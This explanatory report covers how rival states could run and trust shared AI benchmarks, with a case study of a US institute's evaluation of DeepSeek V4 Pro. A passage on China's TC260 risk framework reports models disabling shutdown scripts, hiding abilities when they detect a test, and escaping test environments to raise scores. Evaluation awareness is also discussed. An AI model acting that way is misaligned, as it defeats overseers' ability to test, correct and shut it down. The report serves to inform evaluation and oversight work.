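# Shared international benchmarks for AI models: how to run them and how rival states can trust them

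## What a shared benchmark is and what rivals must be able to trust

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers cite benchmark scores when they launch a model, and *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) links these scores to governments' perceptions of who leads the field. A shared international benchmark is one whose results several states, including rivals, agree to accept. Most of the techniques it needs already exist in some form. The hard part is getting rivals to accept the results, because each government would have to rely on a score it did not produce alone, for a model that a competitor may never let it inspect.

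Evaluation is the wider activity of choosing a benchmark's tasks, running a model on them, scoring the answers and interpreting the results. Developers evaluate their own models, and national institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models for governments.

### From a question to a score

A test item is one task or question in a benchmark. For example, an item might ask how many rolls remain after a bakery fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls. The correct answer, 73, is stored in an answer key. A language model takes in text and produces text, so the evaluator turns the question into a prompt, perhaps adding an instruction to reason first and put the final number on the last line. Software sends the prompt to the model, extracts the number from the reply and compares it with the key. A match scores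 one and anything else scores zero. The benchmark score is the share of items the model gets right.

The harness is the setup used to give the model the test. It consists of the software, the prompts, any tools such as a calculator, and the token budget, which caps how much text the model may produce. Mundane details of the harness can affect scores. If the budget runs out just before the model gives its answer to a sum, the model scores zero on that sum. It also scores zero if the software looks for "73" and the model writes "seventy-three".

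In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes worked through such details. They tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on three benchmarks, including GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems much like the bakery one. The teams met every week, even though their governments were friendly and the model and questions were public. They recorded how much randomness they allowed in the model's choice of words and how long its answers could be, and they tried two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot.

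A score is also an estimate. Suppose a model would get 80% of all items of a given kind right, and the benchmark holds 100 of them. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so any score from about 72% to 88% would be unsurprising. With 1,000 items, the range shrinks to roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. A two-point gap between two countries' models on a short benchmark may well be due to chance.

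A model's score can also depend heavily on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out the model's best performance, for instance by rewording the instructions or allowing more reasoning. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that telling models to "think step by step" significantly improved their performance on many tasks. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises ends up fitting the prompt to those particular questions.

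The network behind the 2024 exercise is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Best Practice* (2026) addresses this problem by advising evaluators to split the items into three sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run. On a 100-item benchmark, that leaves about 25 items for the final score, and the range around a score of 80% widens to 64–96%. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can reserve a bigger share for the final run, but a small one cannot provide both good elicitation and a precise score.

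### Secret questions and secret models

Once a test question is public, the question or its answer can end up in a later model's training data. This is called contamination, and it inflates the model's score because the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that the inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

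The usual remedy is to use held-out test items, which the evaluator keeps from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. For this reason, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, has launched a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment.

Keeping test questions secret is easy when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run it. The evaluator can copy a model such as Llama-3.1 405B onto its own machines, and the developer never sees the questions. With a closed model, either the evaluator exposes the questions by sending them as plain text through the developer's online interface, or the developer hands over the weights, which are its most valuable property and may include a dangerous capability. Companies rely on contracts and promises not to log the questions, but Trask and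 colleagues observe that these still require trust, and that even an honest developer could accidentally train on the questions later.

### Four roles

A shared test involves four jobs. The designer writes the items, the host keeps the machines and the secrets, the operator runs the test, and the auditor checks the other three. A single body can do all four, which is the natural arrangement when a government tests models for its own purposes.

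A Chinese developer could hesitate to send CAISI an unreleased model without suspecting anyone there of dishonesty, because CAISI's mandate creates a conflict of interest. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas, which include tracking strategic competition between the United States and China on AI and protecting American AI from adversaries. A Chinese state laboratory with a similar mandate would trouble the US government just as much.

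A body that held all four roles could choose items that suit its own country's models, copy a foreign model's weights, make little effort to elicit that model's capabilities and then approve its own work, without outsiders being able to notice. If different bodies held the roles, most of these abuses would require an accomplice. However, each additional participant is another person or machine that may see a secret. A neutral auditor is not an easy solution either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to check compliance, points out that third parties would lack the intelligence capabilities of major states, though intelligence sharing may help.

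### What a distrustful state will ask

Rivals must be able to trust that the items are fair. Fairness is hardly an issue for the bakery sum, but it becomes one when the benchmark asks whether a model's answer is safe, biased or lawful, because somebody has to decide what a good answer is. Deshmukh calls a country's ability to design, audit and validate tests that reflect its own languages, laws and risks "evaluation sovereignty". One of Deshmukh's examples is Indian: studies have found caste and religious stereotypes in language models that conventional Western fairness benchmarks capture poorly. This kind of unfairness can occur without bad intent, so it is harder to rule out by examining the designer's motives.

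A state will also want to know whether the operator tested the stated model in the stated way. Developers have already made this unclear on public leaderboards. Meta submitted a specially optimised version of Llama 4 Maverick to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and the version it released to the public reportedly performed worse. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private variants on the same site and published the best result. The tested model can also differ from the stated one without any intent to mislead. Providers may serve the same nominal model with different numerical precision or text-length limits, and NAAIMES warns that its capabilities can then differ materially.

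Whether the tested side is tempted to raise or lower its score depends on the subject. Everyone wants a high score in mathematics, but a low score is often more convenient on a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out what the model can do, is enough to produce a low score. A rival would therefore need to see the prompts, the budget and the number of attempts, as well as proof of which model ran.

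Both sides worry that the test items or the model could leak. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports that ordinary benchmarks typically provide neither verifiable results nor confidentiality for the model and the test data. Engineers have begun to build systems that keep both secret, using chips that encrypt their memory. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the problem is nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

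Finally, everyone must read the score correctly. Suppose a model solves each hard item on 30% of its attempts, independently of the others. With one attempt per item, its expected score is 30%. If the scoring rule gives credit when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both scores are accurate, but a minister who sees only one will draw the wrong conclusion about the other. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. NAAIMES cautions that a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. The same guidance leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope, so ten friendly governments have agreed advice on how to run a test but not yet on how to interpret the result.

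### Why rivals might want a common test, and why they might refuse

Rival states share a danger from misuse of AI by third parties. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that a model can be misused to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen, and proposes that the American and Chinese governments start by discussing how to test for extreme risks. A criminal group will use whichever capable model it can get, so strict testing in one country only partly protects it. Singer also sees some convergence already. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, described the results as similar to Anthropic's own.

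Fear of misjudging each other is a separate and perhaps more durable motive. A government may cut corners to catch up if it overestimates a rival's progress, or be caught unprepared if it underestimates it. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with standard sensors, so that each side knew what the other could see. A common benchmark might similarly help each side know what the other's models can do, though a state could always withhold its best model from testing.

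The third attraction is less duplicated testing. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardising the evaluations behind different countries' rules would let companies operate across borders at lower cost. This argument is stronger for countries that import models from both powers than for the two powers themselves.

One objection to shared benchmarks is that a common test reveals too much. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as a more challenging area for cooperation than research on verification or the drafting of protocols. Elicitation techniques that bring out a model's best performance in a test can also improve its performance outside the test. A good measure of a dangerous capability also gives anyone trying to build that capability a way to track progress. Test questions about cyberattacks or weapons may disclose what their designers know. Singer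 favours talks but would have each side withhold its methods for prompting models to disclose sensitive data, along with specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The insight one government wants also exposes the other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials recommending the talks because they would show Washington Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, a rationale that Beijing can also read.

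The objection is strongest for the subjects where the shared danger is greatest. But states can share a scoring method without sharing elicitation tricks, and they can test less sensitive abilities first.

Critics also fear that a shared benchmark would give false assurance. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how models perform in the real world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that the science of evaluation needs substantial progress before tests can give strong guarantees between states. A passing result endorsed by two rival governments would carry more authority than one endorsed by either alone, and would do more damage if it were wrong. But refusing a shared test would not remove the problem, because each government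 would still rely on its own tests, which have the same weaknesses and fewer people to criticize them.

As of December 2026, national institutes test models routinely but compare methods mostly with institutes in friendly countries. CAISI has voluntary testing arrangements with five American developers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint testing exercises, the third on AI agents. China is not a member. Allies have also tested a rival's model together. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The United States expects to exchange best practices for testing with China in a new official dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China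 AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but there appears to be no benchmark that the two countries run jointly.

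## An example: the US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in late April 2026. About a week later, CAISI reported that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI read DeepSeek's own figures as implying a gap of about two months. Agreement should have been easy in this case, because the model's weights were already public.

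### How CAISI ran the test

CAISI ran V4 on rented cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check that the model was installed correctly, it first repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI got 90%, and DeepSeek had reported 90.1%.

The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. Two of the nine were held out. PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another language. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation; "semi-private" means that a few third parties may have seen the puzzles. The public benchmarks include SWE-Bench Verified (repairing faults in real software), CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking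 challenges), FrontierScience (olympiad and doctoral-level science) and three school mathematics contests.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall rating in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
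| Software | PortBench | held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | held-out | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
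| All | Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

### From scores to months

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a statistical method from school testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. CAISI uses its simplest version, with one parameter per item. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

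p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ, so the logarithm of the odds of success is ability minus difficulty. When two models are compared on the same task, δ cancels, so the stronger model's odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task. This lets CAISI put 35 models on one scale, using results from 16 benchmarks, some of them older than the nine in the table.

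CAISI scales its ratings so that a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above V4, which multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If V4 solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. Each rating has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. Combining the two margins puts the difference between roughly 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's success rate on that task between about 91% and 94%.

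The 12.5-fold increase in odds applies to individual tasks, so it does not mean that GPT-5.5 will score 93% on a benchmark where V4 scores 50%. Suppose V4 solves 90% of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 10% in the hard half, so it scores 50% overall. Multiplying the odds by 12.5 takes GPT-5.5 to 99% on the easy half and 58% on the hard half, which averages 79%. That is close to the actual results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

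The statistical model's main assumption, that one number describes a system's ability in every subject, fits V4 rather badly. Opus 4.6, made by the American developer Anthropic, rates 199 points higher, so under this assumption it should beat V4 on every benchmark. But V4 scored higher on four of the nine, though never by more than five points.

To turn points into months, CAISI looks for when American models reached V4's level, and it settles on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, eight months before V4. Sampling error in V4's rating is too small to explain the dispute over whether the gap is two months or eight. If GPT-5 stood near 800 points, the rise to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 averaged about 33 points a month, so V4's 28-point margin of error equals less than a month of progress.

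### Why the verdicts differ

CAISI derived the two-month figure itself, by noting that V4's scores in DeepSeek's table resembled those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a preview version of the model and puts it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier on reasoning. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, considered that range broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. So DeepSeek's own estimate was closer to CAISI's than the two-month figure suggests.

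CAISI and DeepSeek also hardly disagreed about any measurement, because they mostly used different benchmarks. Only two of CAISI's nine, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, appear in DeepSeek's table. **The developer's choice of benchmarks** is therefore an obvious possible explanation for their different conclusions, though the evidence for it is mixed. DeepSeek reported no cyber benchmark and no ARC-AGI-2 score, and V4 did poorly on both in CAISI's tests. However, DeepSeek did publish some unfavorable results, such as 38.3% on Apex, a set of hard mathematics problems, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 60.9%. DeepSeek also had no access to PortBench, so it could not have chosen to leave it out.

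CAISI's choice of benchmarks deserves the same scrutiny. Five of the nine, including the three on which V4 fell furthest behind, were absent from the table in CAISI's previous evaluation of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. An innocent explanation is that evaluators retire tests that the best models have mastered, and harder tests separate models better. Outsiders can see which benchmarks each side used and left out, but they have only CAISI's word that it finalized its list before seeing results.

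**Contamination** would produce the pattern CAISI found, in which V4 compared better with Opus 4.6 on public benchmarks than on held-out ones. On the public benchmarks, V4 was one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and two points ahead on FrontierScience. On the held-out ones, it was 16 points behind on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The fairest comparison is within software engineering, where V4 was 5 points behind on public tasks and 16 on held-out ones.

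However, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile as V4. It beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience but scored 19 points lower on PortBench. V4 also trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. Kimi K2 Thinking had shown a similar split in November 2025, in a comparison that included no secret questions. It scored 93.1% against GPT-5's 91.8% on a mathematics contest, but 40% against 73.5% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. The split seems to come from the kind of task, since Chinese models do well on short questions with a definite answer and worse on long jobs that require tools. Contamination may add to this, but the scores can be explained without it.

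Outsiders can test part of the contamination explanation by writing new questions and putting them to a downloaded copy of V4. They cannot inspect its training data or see PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 is easier to check independently, because the ARC Prize Foundation holds the puzzles and can run them itself. The foundation accepts donations from AI laboratories but gives sponsors no privileged access to the secret sets.

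A Chinese critic could also fairly point out that the questions were not kept equally secret from all developers. CAISI ran V4 on servers it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that it normally sends questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. If any developer has had a chance to collect the held-out questions, it is more likely to be an American one.

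The comparison between models depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and splits that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so its 120 puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) count as much as all three mathematics contests together. In a rough calculation from the raw percentages, V4 trails Opus 4.6 by an average of 7.7 points if each domain has equal weight, and by 4.8 points if each benchmark does. If only science and mathematics are counted, V4 is slightly ahead.

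A later evaluation hints at how this affects the verdict in months. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a suite that dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a new cyber benchmark. On seven of the eight benchmarks that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4. On the eighth, the hacking challenges, it led by seven points. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, whereas it had matched V4 with GPT-5, from August 2025. That four-month difference may come partly from real progress in cyber skills and partly from the new suite. Anyone can redo the rough calculations above, but a proper refit needs task-by-task results, and CAISI's report gives only averages.

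**Harness and budget** explain a few percentage points of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's table gives V4 80.6% and Opus 4.6 80.8%, while CAISI measured 74% and 79%. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of prompts, software and token budgets. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a working memory of 512,000 tokens. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens, counting output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. The model rereads its history at each step, so total input can be much larger than new input. An attempt that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and processes 10 million input tokens in total uses 346,000 weighted tokens.

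With the different setup, V4 scored about seven points lower and Opus 4.6 about two points lower. V4's score alone had a standard error of 2.8 points, so chance could account for much of that difference. Prompts can have effects of the same size. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without the developer's recommended prompt, its mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. A larger token budget may matter less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AISI, matched V4 with the same American model on AISI's short hacking tasks with either 2.5 million tokens per attempt or 50 million per task, although the tests with the larger budget used a fuller set of tasks.

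Outsiders can check this explanation best. The public tasks, V4's weights and CAISI's testing software are available, so a laboratory in Beijing could rerun SWE-Bench Verified under both setups. It would have more trouble checking the American side of the comparison, because CAISI seems to have tested a version of GPT-5.5 that the public cannot get. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran GPT-5.5 with the developer's outer safeguards switched off, and GPT-5.5's scores in that report match those in the V4 report, which suggests that they come from the same runs.

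The evidence points to the mix of subjects as the largest cause. V4 was close to the frontier in mathematics and science but far from it in hacking, long programming jobs and abstract puzzles. Each side's verdict depended on how much it tested each of these subjects.

### Was the gap widening?

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's chart as evidence of a widening gap and contrasted it with the index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, which showed a roughly constant gap. In its text, CAISI says only that the United States "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

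The two readings can both be right, because a country that stays exactly eight months behind an accelerating rival falls further behind in points. If GPT-5 was near V4's level, the American rating rose by about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 added another 260 by April.

V4 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in April, against 60 for GPT-5.5 and 54 for the best open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, led the index with 51 when Artificial Analysis introduced the index's fourth version, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. That would put V4 between four and five months behind GPT-5.2. But the index itself changes. By the end of July, Artificial Analysis (2026) had the unchanged V4 Pro at 44, a drop of eight points,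 which equals its gap to GPT-5.5 in April.

Other estimates of the gap are both larger and smaller than CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. AISI put V4 about five months behind on short hacking tasks and further behind on simulated attacks against a whole network. It also found that the cyber gap between open-weight and closed models had narrowed since 2025, but acknowledged that it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. By November 2026, the top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the top Chinese model 47, after another change to the index's method, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

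The same argument came up again in July with Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public text ranking. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of writing attack code, it never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the best models reached it in 20 on average. The British and American institutes agreed on these numbers, but their countries are allies. Their findings don't contradict the public ranking, since a model can be popular for chat and mediocre at hacking.

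### "Adversary AI"

Chinese readers had reason to distrust CAISI before it tested V4. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In CAISI's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Besides measuring capabilities, CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the two governments would be very unlikely to agree on which answers counted as misleading.

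None of this shows that the V4 numbers are wrong. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score and published its budgets. It also reported that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, though in 2025 it had found the opposite about DeepSeek's prices. If CAISI only wanted to embarrass DeepSeek, it would have had little reason to publish the newer finding.

Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly responded to the V4 evaluation. The closest official statement is about a different accusation, that Moonshot AI built Kimi K3 by distillation (training a model on another model's output). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected that accusation in a July 2026 press release, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and argued that companies in both countries use the technique widely.

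### What a joint test could have settled

The dispute over harnesses would have been the easiest to settle. American and Chinese operators could have run V4 and Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified with both harnesses, allowing the same number of attempts, and published all four results. They could also have given each other the list of benchmarks before V4 came out, so that neither side had to trust the other's account of how the benchmarks were chosen.

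A joint test could have narrowed the contamination dispute by adding held-out tasks written in China to those written in the United States. If V4's score had dropped as much on the Chinese tasks as on PortBench, the drop would have been hard to blame on the American choice of tasks. Even then, a drop on new tasks could mean that V4 had memorised old ones or that the new ones were harder, and only inspecting the training data would show which for certain. The American models would still have needed protection from leaks, which V4 did not need because it ran on the evaluators' own servers.

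No experiment can determine whether hacking should count as much as mathematics. The two governments could agree on weights, or publish five domain scores and no total, which would also have removed the single figure that newspapers quoted. They could still dispute the lag in months, because it depends on which American model marks the frontier and because laboratories in both countries may have better unreleased models. A joint score also wouldn't settle whether Moonshot trained on the output of American models, or stop a minister from calling a five-month gap dominance.

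## Deciding what to test together

V4's standing depended more on the choice of subjects than on any single measurement, so rival governments need to agree on subjects before they argue about prompts or budgets. They also have to decide how much to share on each subject, since a government might be willing to explain how it tests for hacking skills but refuse to show anyone the tests.

### Methods, items or results

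States can share their methods, their test items, or their results on named models. For example, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. They could share the method by explaining that the attack has 32 steps, the budget is fixed, and the score is the average number of steps completed. They could share the items by handing over the simulated network, and the results by disclosing that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps.

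Without the elicitation tricks, methods reveal little beyond how thorough the evaluators are. Bucknall and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent for this kind of sharing. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. But a common method doesn't make benchmark scores comparable. If each country builds its own network, 17 steps on one may be harder than 25 on the other.

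Common items solve that problem, but they show a rival what their designers know and which weaknesses those designers consider important. A government also can't take the items back once the rival's developers can train on them.

How much a result reveals depends on the model. Beijing learns little from a published score for an open-weight model such as V4, because it could measure the model itself. The score of an unreleased American model might be the most sensitive fact in the exercise. Governments can share results without sharing the test questions, as CAISI did with PortBench, but the rival then has to take the score on trust.

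Talks can fail over this before anyone has picked a subject. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Chinese researchers argue that a meaningful safety assessment requires access to the system, and people in Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed to set up the channel in September 2026. A proposal for "joint testing" in that channel would need to state which of the three it means.

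### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks for a state that cooperates with a rival on AI safety research:

- The work may advance AI capabilities in general, including dangerous ones.
- It may help the rival more, which worries the leading country most.
- It may expose secrets outside AI. For example, estimating how much damage an AI system could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks.
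- It may give a hostile partner an opening, for instance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

They use these risks to explain why evaluations are harder to share than verification research or protocols. Researchers working on verification look for ways to confirm claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A successful check mostly confirms what the developer already knew, so it rarely makes the model better. Protocols are written records of what all the parties already know. An evaluation, however, can uncover abilities that nobody knew about. Joint testing may also give a partner privileged access to the model and the testing systems, and prompting techniques can leak.

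This ranking seems right for a joint test of a closed model's hacking skills, but it is too coarse to settle what to test. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in writing a benchmark together and note that a test for false or biased content need not reveal secrets. Prompting techniques can also lose their value quickly once they are widely known, so leaking a prompt matters less than it seems. Developers have already built "think step by step" into the standing instructions of some models, so an evaluator who shares that technique reveals no secret.

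Verification and protocols have problems too. Designing checks that run on chips can require deep knowledge of a rival's hardware, and a partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. States and companies have often used standard-setting to advance their own interests. A shared benchmark needs an evaluation, a protocol for running it and a way to verify which model ran, so governments can't skip evaluation and work together only on the two easier areas. The risk of a joint evaluation depends mostly on its subject and on how much the parties share.

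### Subjects on both countries' lists

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an official list of AI risks. The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), sorts them into flaws in the technology itself, dangers in its use, and wider effects on society.

Cyber attack and loss of human control feature prominently. TC260 warns that AI lets attackers launch complex operations with plain-language instructions, and that AI agents may start attacks on their own while pursuing legitimate goals. It also describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities after detecting a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. A day after the release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's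 *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

The previous version, Framework 2.0, already covered weapons. It warned that extremists could acquire dangerous knowledge through AI, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported, and proposed excluding sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data from training. A South Korean comparison, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, finds that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans.

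The United States has no single equivalent. A June 2026 executive order deals with cyber capabilities, Congress is debating proposals about superintelligence, and the Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, according to Asia Society. Chinese and US policies also seem to address a similar scale of harm. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe partly by billions of dollars in damage, and finds this consistent with both China's disaster relief plan and California's AI law.

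Outside these three subjects, the lists differ. OhmyNews points to Chinese entries with no American counterpart, including threats to state ideology and "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits them. TC260 also classes other countries' export controls as a supply-chain risk inherent in AI. The United States is very unlikely to agree to a benchmark that measures the harm done by its own export controls on chips.

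A subject on both lists may still rank differently on each. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The choice of what to measure can also favour one side. TC260 observes that outsiders have trouble auditing the safeguards of closed models, and that users can strip the safeguards from open ones. Chinese developers release their weights more often than American ones, so a benchmark that only measured how well safeguards survive tampering would mostly embarrass Chinese developers, while one that only measured how easily outsiders can audit a model would embarrass American developers. The parties could include both measures.

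### Weighing the subjects

The table shows how the four risks apply to the three common subjects and to two others, behaviour across languages and military decision support. The last column is a judgement about where rivals could reasonably start.

| Subject | Who gains | What could leak | Harmless substitute | What to share first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Both powers and everyone else | Steps towards a weapon | Partial: ordinary laboratory problems | Methods and substitute items |
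| Cyber attack | Both, against criminals; the weaker side may learn more | Unpatched flaws, attack techniques, limits of detection | Good: invented networks with planted flaws | Methods |
| Loss of human control | Both powers and everyone else | Ways to make a model misbehave | Good: simulated shutdowns and permissions | Items, and results on released models |
| Behaviour across languages | Mainly countries that import models | Very little | Not needed | Items and results |
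| Military decision support | Both, if it prevents escalation | Doctrine and the quality of military systems | Partial: fictional crises | Methods and fictional items |

Asia Society suggests that weapons-related risks may be the easiest topic for early technical exchange, because neither power wants third parties to acquire biological or chemical weapons. But a realistic test item can itself be dangerous. To test whether a model can help someone past a difficult step in making a weapon, the designer has to describe the step and store the solution in the answer key.

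A substitute could test whether a model can work out why a harmless bacterium won't grow, which takes some of the same laboratory skill. This would understate the danger of a model trained specifically on weapons material, and overstate it for one that is an excellent laboratory assistant but has little information about weapons. The second case is more likely if the developer has followed TC260's advice to remove sensitive training data.

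Each government could check the substitute privately by giving several open-weight models both the shared test and its own secret one. Suppose the two tests rank six models identically, except that the first and second swap places, as do the fifth and sixth. A standard measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Here four models are one place off, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That sounds reassuring, but stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, and a mathematics contest might produce a similar figure. A more telling check would use models of similar general ability that differ in how much biology they have learned. The governments could then tell each other whether the substitute worked without revealing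 a single secret item.

Tests of cyber attack skills have better substitutes for real targets. Breaking into an invented network takes much the same skill as breaking into a real one, and nobody has to disclose an unpatched flaw in real software. Chinese institutions are also interested in the subject. According to AI Safety in China, the think tank that played down loss of control also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

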